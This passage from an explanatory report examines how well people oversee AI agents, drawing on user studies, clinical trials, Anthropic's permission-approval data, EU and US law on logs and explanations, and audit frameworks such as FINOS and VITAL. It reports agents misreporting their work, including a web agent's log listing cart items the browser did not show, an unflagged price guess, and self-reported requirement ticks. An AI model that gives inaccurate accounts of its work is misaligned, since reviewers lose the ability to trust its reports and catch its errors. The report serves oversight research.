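Dixon's only case study is an agent that manages investments. Each month, a language model received market and economic data and gave the probability that the economy was in each of five states. A program turned these probabilities into forecasts of returns, and then into a portfolio. Dixon tested whether the beliefs were *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time:

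| State | Average probability given | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7% | 28% |
| Soft landing | 8% | 22% |
| Inflation shock | 17% | 17% |
| Recession | 14% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55% | 33% |

The model greatly overestimated the chance of a crisis, yet the portfolio did well. It earned about 16% a year, less than the 23% from splitting the money equally between the assets, but its value swung much less. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.68, compared with 1.26 for the equal split. Someone who checked only the result would probably have approved the agent. The overestimates may have made the portfolio more cautious, which would not help in every market.

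This illustrates well why separate tests are useful, but it is weak evidence that they work. There were only 18 monthly decisions, and the gap for crises could be due to chance. Nobody can observe the true state of the economy, so Dixon assigned the states afterwards from market returns. Using the model's beliefs raised the Sharpe ratio to only 1.68, from 1.60 with market data alone.

Matching averages can also be misleading. The beliefs about inflation shocks look almost perfect in the table, but a constant forecast of 17% would have matched the average just as well without distinguishing one month from another. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, is lower for better predictions. The model's score for inflation shocks was 0.142, slightly worse than the 0.139 that the constant forecast would have scored.

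Applying the method to the charity's agent would be harder. Dixon's program calculated the portfolio from the stated probabilities, so they were certain to influence the decision. If the charity asked its agent how sure it was about Hall A, the agent might give a number it hadn't used to make the booking. The charity would also need many past bookings with known outcomes to test whether such numbers were calibrated. And someone has to list the possible states in advance, so the agent couldn't give a probability to a broken lift if nobody had listed it.

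## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

People can catch errors that no automated check would find. For example, a volunteer who visited Hall A last week would know that the lift is broken, even if no web page mentions it. But people can also accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this tendency *automation bias*, in which people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*.

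### Watching a web agent at work

The aquarium task came from the first of three user studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran at Microsoft and published in February 2026. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total.

In the first study, participants gave the Magentic-UI agent several tasks at once. They could watch its browser, read a list of its actions with summaries, and look through its screenshots. Only half of the participants whose agent guessed the aquarium's youth price noticed the guess, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. When the agent ordered a pizza, the participant believed its log,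 which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

Many participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter versions for the second study:

- *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- *Citation* explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- *Specification* listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

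Participants judged whether finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each design, and could always open the full record. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
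|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if one step fails, and the flowchart emphasised the plan. Others accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence, though they had not always looked at all of it.

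The percentages imply 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst designs differed by only six verdicts. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder.

### A better display and the same number of missed errors

For the third study, the researchers added the specification list to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. The list now showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

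Reviewers' overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display. This was an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have made reviewers moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

The published averages also imply that the new display did not help participants catch more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old display.

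When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.64 with the old one. The confidence interval for this effect, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and there were only 11 such judgements per display. Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

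The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the easiest parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could search the web, many did the task themselves, which few people would do in ordinary use. This may have hidden differences between the displays.

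### Checks that cannot expose the error

Reviewers may miss errors because they don't check, or because they check the wrong things. In October, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues recorded what 36 people did while overseeing a coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Each participant asked the agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two failed a set of tests, and two passed the tests but each contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

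Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case through the stages that lead to a repair:

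| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where participants reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not realise what it meant.

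Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, because those who found a defect also had to spend time repairing it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

Seeing a test fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came between the failed test and the defect. Only six people were in the second group, so this result may not replicate. The overall fix rate also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of one kind and 8% of another.

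### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has larger and better-controlled trials, although they mostly test advice on a single case rather than an agent's long run. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

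Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That gap is an average over all six cases, but the second group's advice was flawed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

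The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant produced diagnoses in every one but displayed them only in some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 56% of consultations where its diagnoses were displayed and 39% where they were hidden. Doctors and models often make the same mistake independently, so only the 17-point difference may be overreliance, and it was not statistically significant. The assistant did raise the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis, from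 62% to 75%.

Experience helps reviewers catch some errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made the suggestions correct for the first ten images to win the radiologists' trust.

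Some evidence points to a smaller effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts worked in their own field. Many of the studies that found the bias had paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. But wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who were experts diagnosing illnesses. They were not treating real patients, so the size of the effect in a hospital remains uncertain.

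### Are people with AI worse than either alone?

The most cited evidence on this subject is a review of 106 experiments, and it is easy to misquote. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, cite it as finding that teams of people and AI perform worse on average "than either alone". The review itself, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, makes two separate comparisons:

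- People with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39).
- People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (interval 0.53 to 0.74).

So AI usually helped the people who used it, but on average an organisation would have done better still by leaving the decision entirely to the stronger party. Much depended on which party that was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment:

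| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, but that people who are worse at it than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

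The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of options, so they provide little direct evidence about reviewing an agent's research. If the pattern still holds, human review will add less accuracy where models become more accurate than the reviewers, and will add the most where the reviewer knows something the model doesn't.

### Approving an agent's requests

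Many agents ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the fullest data on how people respond. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 999 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Measuring vigilance therefore requires inserting requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

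An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, where losing a file would not have affected them. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

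Anthropic doesn't report how long people looked at each request, but it says developers can face dozens or hundreds a day. At one minute each, 100 requests would take an hour and forty minutes, which is probably more than most developers would spend on them.

The same users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, so users can compare it with what they want, whereas a permission request may concern one technical command among hundreds. The rejection rate shows that people were reading the plans, but a rejected plan was not necessarily wrong, since the user may only have preferred a different approach.

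### Listing assumptions and missing information

Participants in the Microsoft studies liked the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. One participant ranked the specification design first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". If an agent reports "youth price not found; estimated at $25", the reviewer knows which figure to check.

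The controlled study nevertheless found no clear gain in accuracy from a display that included both features. One likely reason is that the list depended on the agent's account of its own work. It would omit any assumption the agent didn't recognise as one, and two participants suspected that a very short list was incomplete. A tick would be stronger evidence if it came from a fixed check.

A warning from outside the agent can help reviewers catch its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4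 to 13.9).

The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped. It also used errors that people had inserted, which other models may recognise easily. The other three models might share a mistake that ChatGPT itself made, and the traffic light would then be green.

### Judging before seeing the answer

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people were much less accurate at matching faces when an AI gave them wrong advice. One remedy is for reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer, and the paper cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance.

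Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists classified cases, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 7. Accuracy fell much more among the mammogram readers, who saw the AI's suggestion from the start, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to the order alone.

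Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a system based on GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterward, and the difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's analysis raised the second group's score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these parts.

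Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good policy. Their trial can't show whether judging first protects people when the AI is wrong. It did show that physicians' answers can influence the AI. When the physician went first, the system received their answer, and its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from an agent should therefore keep their own opinion out of its context.

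Judging first is less practical for long tasks, because a reviewer who has already found the aquarium's prices and done the calculation doesn't need the agent. The reviewer can instead list the requirements beforehand, which takes only a few minutes, and leave the search to the agent.

### Reviewing a sample in depth

An organisation that can't review every decision carefully could thoroughly examine a random sample. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a month and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 for four minutes each, roughly the time participants spent in Microsoft's controlled study, would take 67 hours. If reviewers caught 13 in 24 errors, as in that study, they would find about 27 of the 50. They would probably find fewer, because attention fades over hundreds of cases.

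The same reviewers could instead spend an hour on each of 60 decisions. The probability that they find at least one error is

1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ

where *q* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors that a reviewer detects and *n* is the number of decisions in the sample. If *q* is 5% and the reviewers detect every error, the probability is 95%. If they detect only 54%, it is 81%, and they will also underestimate the error rate by almost half.

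The sample would contain only about three of the 50 errors, so it would leave most of the affected people unprotected. But the organisation can use it to estimate how often the agent is wrong and to learn what kinds of errors it makes, including those that no automated check has flagged. If thorough reviewers find no errors in 60 decisions, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. Sampling therefore suits frequent decisions that someone can reverse, while a deposit or the cancellation of a hospital contract needs review before it takes effect.

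The organisation also needs to know *d*, which it can estimate as Anthropic did, by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Telling reviewers the results may help them improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three functions had performed, the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the rise. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay more attention to this kind of learning.

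### Time and authority

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers need more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the answer depends on the task. More time would not have helped the programmers who reran the same example, because they didn't know which test would expose the defect.

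None of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority, so the argument that reviewers need authority rests on reasoning and examples. Finding an error achieves nothing if the reviewer can't change the decision. Many employees at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could not see who made the final decision about a contract. An organisation might meet a legal duty to have a person approve each decision and still give that person no practical way to refuse.

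Interfaces can also restrict reviewers. Participants using Magentic-UI could only accept or reject an action that needed their approval, but several wanted to propose an alternative. Others wanted to return to the faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there. Without that option, a reviewer who notices a small error has to accept it or start again.

### What reviewers know that the agent does not

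For dangerous shell commands, where the right answer depends mostly on technical facts, Anthropic's figures are a fair argument for relying mainly on an automated check rather than on human reviewers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The argument is weaker when the right answer depends on what someone wants, because users can't always state their wishes in advance. In the first Microsoft study, several participants changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found, for example by adding dishes after reading a menu. One switched from ordering at a single restaurant to comparing several. Better models would not remove the need to ask these people, because they had not yet decided what they wanted.

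Even a careful reviewer might also miss local knowledge that isn't in the trace. The charity's volunteers may know, for example, that the car park floods or that the hall's owner cancels bookings at short notice.

People can contribute such knowledge both before and after the agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Most of the experiments in this section tested only reviewing the result. The charity could ask a member who uses a wheelchair to look at the shortlist of halls before the agent pays a deposit. That member might well know about the lift, and could mention it without reading the trace.

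## What do laws and standards require, and who holds the evidence?

A person who loses out because of an agent's decision usually can't read the trace, replay the run or question the reviewer. What they can find out depends on which company kept the records and what they can legally demand.

Suppose a nurse in Vienna asks her bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses an agent that a software company built on a large developer's model. The agent gets a report from a credit reference agency, searches the web for news about her employer, and recommends refusing the loan because of an "existing default" and "uncertain employment". A loan officer accepts the recommendation in under a minute. The nurse receives a letter that gives insufficient creditworthiness as the only reason.

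Both of the agent's reasons are wrong, and both came from unchecked information. The default is an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. The doubt about her job comes from an old news article about a plan to close her hospital. The city later dropped the plan.

### Who holds which records

| Company | Records it probably holds | What the nurse can demand from it |
|---|---|---|
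| Credit reference agency | Its file on her, the source of each entry, its scoring method | Her data and its source, and often an explanation of her score |
| Bank | Her application, the credit report, the recommendation, the officer's approval | Her data, and in some cases an explanation of the decision |
| Agent builder | The agent's instructions, tools and settings, and perhaps its traces | Usually nothing directly |
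| Model developer | The model's version history and, for a time, perhaps its raw reasoning | Usually nothing directly |

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people send requests about their data to the organisation that decides why and how to use it. Here, those organisations are the agency and the bank. The builder and the developer would normally process her data on the bank's behalf, so she has to ask the bank, which then has to ask them.

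The bank may therefore owe her an explanation that it lacks the records to give. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Jankov and Piernot published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this as a common problem. Companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log what goes in and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds behind a particular result. With such a log, the bank could show that the agent recommended a refusal but not that it had read the article about the hospital.

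### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The GDPR entitles the nurse to a copy of her data and to any available information about its source. That would probably be enough to reveal the error, because she would see that the phone bill isn't hers. For certain automated decisions, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

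A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the EU Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any mismatch between the result it had disclosed to CK and the result of the actual profiling.

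*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing only an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

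The phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, so a bank could not safely just repeat the reasons its agent gives. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a replay. A bank with a fixed scoring formula could delete the phone bill and recalculate the score, but a bank with an agent would need to run it many times with and without the bill.

Sending the nurse the whole trace would not satisfy the duty either, since the Court also ruled out detailed step-by-step descriptions that are not concise and intelligible. But a short explanation might leave out the article about the hospital, because the ruling concerns how a company used someone's personal data, and the bank could argue that the article is not data about the nurse. She would then clear up the phone bill, apply again, and perhaps be refused again because of the article.

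Companies can't withhold information simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. This works for records the company can read, but a bank that received its model's reasoning only in encrypted form would have no readable version to submit.

The right to information about the logic also depends on how far the decision was automated. The bank could argue that its loan officer made the decision, so adding a reviewer, even one who catches few errors, can weaken customers' claim to an explanation. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover an agent whose recommendations officers almost always accept.

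### Logging, oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed many of them because the necessary technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date the postponed rules start to apply to the group of uses that includes credit.

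The amendment changed the dates but not the wording of the provisions below. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the full text of the Act.

| Provision | Requirement | Applies to credit systems from | Would it expose the nurse's two errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can record events automatically | December 2027 | Only if the log includes what the agent read |
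| Articles 19 and 26 | The builder and the bank keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 | It preserves the evidence, if there is any |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people with authority can understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 | Only if a reviewer checks the two facts |
| Article 86 | The bank explains the system's role and the main elements of its decision | August 2026, at least formally | Yes, if the bank names both facts |

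Article 12 requires a credit system's log to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list what the log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include details such as the database searched and the input that led to a match. A credit agent's log might therefore record "web search completed" without the text of the web article it found. Each company must keep only the logs under its control, so the bank doesn't have to keep a trace that only the builder holds.

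The oversight rules require more than a signature. Article 14 even requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The loan officer could have the right training and the power to refuse, and still approve in under a minute because the screen shows only "existing default". In experiments, trained reviewers missed many errors even under better conditions than the loan officer's.

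Article 86 is the most useful of these provisions for exposing an unchecked input, because it gives the reasons to the person most likely to recognise the mistake. It applies even when a human made the final decision, and it fills gaps left by other EU law, such as the GDPR. It would help less if the error were in something the nurse couldn't judge, such as a wrong figure for the average income in her profession.

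The nurse could cite Article 86 in December 2026, but the bank would have reasonable grounds to dispute whether it applies. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

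That exemption could last for years, because if the builder sells one copy of its credit agent before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. In its explanation of the exemption, the European Union doesn't say whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, although an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its model.

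The Act also doesn't require an outside body to inspect a credit agent before it goes on sale. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. Builders assess their own products for the other uses.

### Getting evidence from suppliers

From December 2027, Article 25 will require the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the builder needs to comply. The supplier of a general-purpose model must do this even if it releases the model as open source. The July amendment also made breaches punishable by fines.

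A builder could use this to insist on notice of every model update, but its right to the raw reasoning behind a particular refusal is less clear. The article requires what is "necessary" for compliance, and Article 12 requires records of events, not of a model's reasoning. The agreement helps the builder but not the bank or the nurse.

If the bank instead turns a general-purpose agent into a credit assessor, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the builder's legal duties. The original supplier must give the bank technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. But the supplier avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that ignores such a term would take on the provider's duties without a right to the evidence it needs to meet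 them.

Authorities can obtain more evidence than customers can. A body that enforces equality law, for instance, can ask the authority supervising AI products for documents, and that authority must request them from the builder or the bank if necessary. These documents could reveal a pattern across thousands of refusals that no single applicant would notice, such as a search tool that keeps returning outdated articles.

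The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have given applicants another route to evidence, by letting courts order companies to disclose it when a high-risk system was suspected of causing damage. The EU has since withdrawn the proposal (Medsker and Virmani, 2026, *The accountability vacuum*).

### US bank guidance leaves agents out

US regulators have long told banks how to validate the models they use. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls.

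If the nurse had applied to a large American bank, the guidance could have covered a statistical model that calculated her credit score, but not the agent that read the score and recommended refusing her. The guidance is not binding even for the score, although regulators can act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. US credit law separately requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons they were refused.

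Some of the guidance would be useful for agents anyway. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. That comparison wouldn't help in the nurse's case, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have.

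Under the guidance, banks should understand and validate the products they buy, even when suppliers withhold their code, data or methods. The agencies also announced a public request for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

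### FINOS: from no records to a full audit trail

Voluntary standards are more specific about agents. FINOS, an organisation that develops open-source resources for finance, publishes a catalogue of AI controls. Its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* sets out four tiers of record-keeping, and FINOS asks organisations to write down why they chose their tier.

| Tier | What the organisation keeps | What an auditor could learn about the nurse |
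|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events, such as log-ins, and the reason for keeping nothing more | Almost nothing |
| 1 | Prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, in enough detail to reproduce a problem | That the agent used the credit report and the article |
| 2 | Also the reasoning the agent writes before each tool call | Why the agent said it took each step |
| 3 | Also the customer and business context, with protection against tampering | The same, with better evidence that nobody altered it |

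Tier 0 is for low-stakes work where a leak would do more harm than a missing record. Human review replaces the detailed audit trail. This is sensible for an agent that drafts code, since programmers can inspect and test the finished code. But if reviewers miss an error, nobody can later trace its source, and the organisation has no records to measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Moving from Tier 0 to Tier 1 helps most with finding unchecked inputs, provided the organisation keeps the text of each source and not only its name. Tier 2 adds reasoning that may not be faithful, and Tier 3 mainly protects and enlarges the record. An auditor would still have to compare the phone bill with the nurse's real debts.

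FINOS considers Tiers 0 and 1 insufficient for high-risk systems under the AI Act and Tier 3 sufficient, but concedes that organisations can't fully reach Tier 3 with models whose providers hide their reasoning. This is FINOS's standard, not a legal requirement, since Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning. A bank could therefore comply with Article 12 without reaching Tier 3. It could also build an expensive Tier 3 record without checking any sources.

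FINOS also warns that logs only the operator can produce or vouch for may meet the letter of Article 12 while weakening its purpose. It recommends records that outsiders can verify without privileged access, such as tamper-evident logs. The catalogue doesn't offer test results showing that these controls help auditors find errors.

### VITAL: matching the evidence to the risk

VITAL, a framework for validating agents in drug development, goes beyond record-keeping. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, published it in November. An organisation using it works through four layers:

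1. It defines what the agent is for, what it must not do, and how risky its use is.
2. It sets up controls, such as a list of approved sources and limits on the agent's tools.
3. It tests the agent's behaviour, including its searches, tool calls and handovers as well as its final answers.
4. It documents the evidence in proportion to the risk.

The risk score is

*R* = *A* × *V* × *T* × *P*

*A* ranges from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. *V* and *T* range from 1 to 1.5 and rise when the agent's actions are harder to reverse or to understand. *P* ranges from 1 to 3, depending on the possible effect on patients. An agent that recommends hospitals for a clinical trial scores 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1, or about 6.9, a moderate risk. Scores of 10 or more count as high risk, and scores of 20 or more as very high. The framework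 also sets minimum risk categories for uses that affect patients more directly.

The researchers chose these multipliers for illustration. When they used smaller ones, three of their four examples moved down a category:

| Use | Original score | Score with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Studying diseases and their treatments | 10.0 (high) | 8.8 (moderate) |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9 (moderate) | 6.1 (moderate) |
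| Rescuing slow recruitment | 11.7 (high) | 8.0 (moderate) |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4 (very high) | 17.6 (high) |

The category determines how much testing an agent needs, so an organisation could choose multipliers that reduce its testing workload. Burugupalli and colleagues expect organisations to calibrate the numbers themselves, and they say another industry would need its own measure of consequences in place of *P*.

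VITAL's minimum record for each run would fill most of the gaps that Jankov and Piernot describe. The record includes the instructions, retrieved sources, tool calls and their outputs, model and agent versions, errors, human review and any later actions. The framework also calls for tests with missing or conflicting data. Such a test might show that the trial-site agent ranks a hospital highly without data on whether it has staff to spare.

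If the bank had adapted VITAL, a list of approved sources might have kept out the old news article, but it would not have kept out the phone bill, because the bank would surely have approved the credit agency. Testing the agent on applicants with common names might have revealed that it accepts debts without matching dates of birth, but only if someone had thought of that test.

VITAL also sets a stricter test of human oversight than the AI Act's general wording. Oversight counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. The loan officer had the authority, but an approval screen that hides the credit report and the article would not give the officer enough information to meet this test.

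The evidence so far shows how someone could apply the framework, but it doesn't show that the framework catches errors. The researchers drew on 113 documents and on interviews with 18 experts. Two of their four examples are real AstraZeneca systems, described without confidential details, and the other two are illustrations. Most of the researchers work for AstraZeneca, the research company IQVIA or the chipmaker NVIDIA, and AstraZeneca supported the project.

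A planned evaluation of VITAL would cover three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA over 12 to 18 months. It may measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk category and what share of known failures the tests detect. A further proposal is to change a system in ways that should or should not affect its risk, without telling the assessors which changes are which, to see whether VITAL requires more evidence only when the risk should change.
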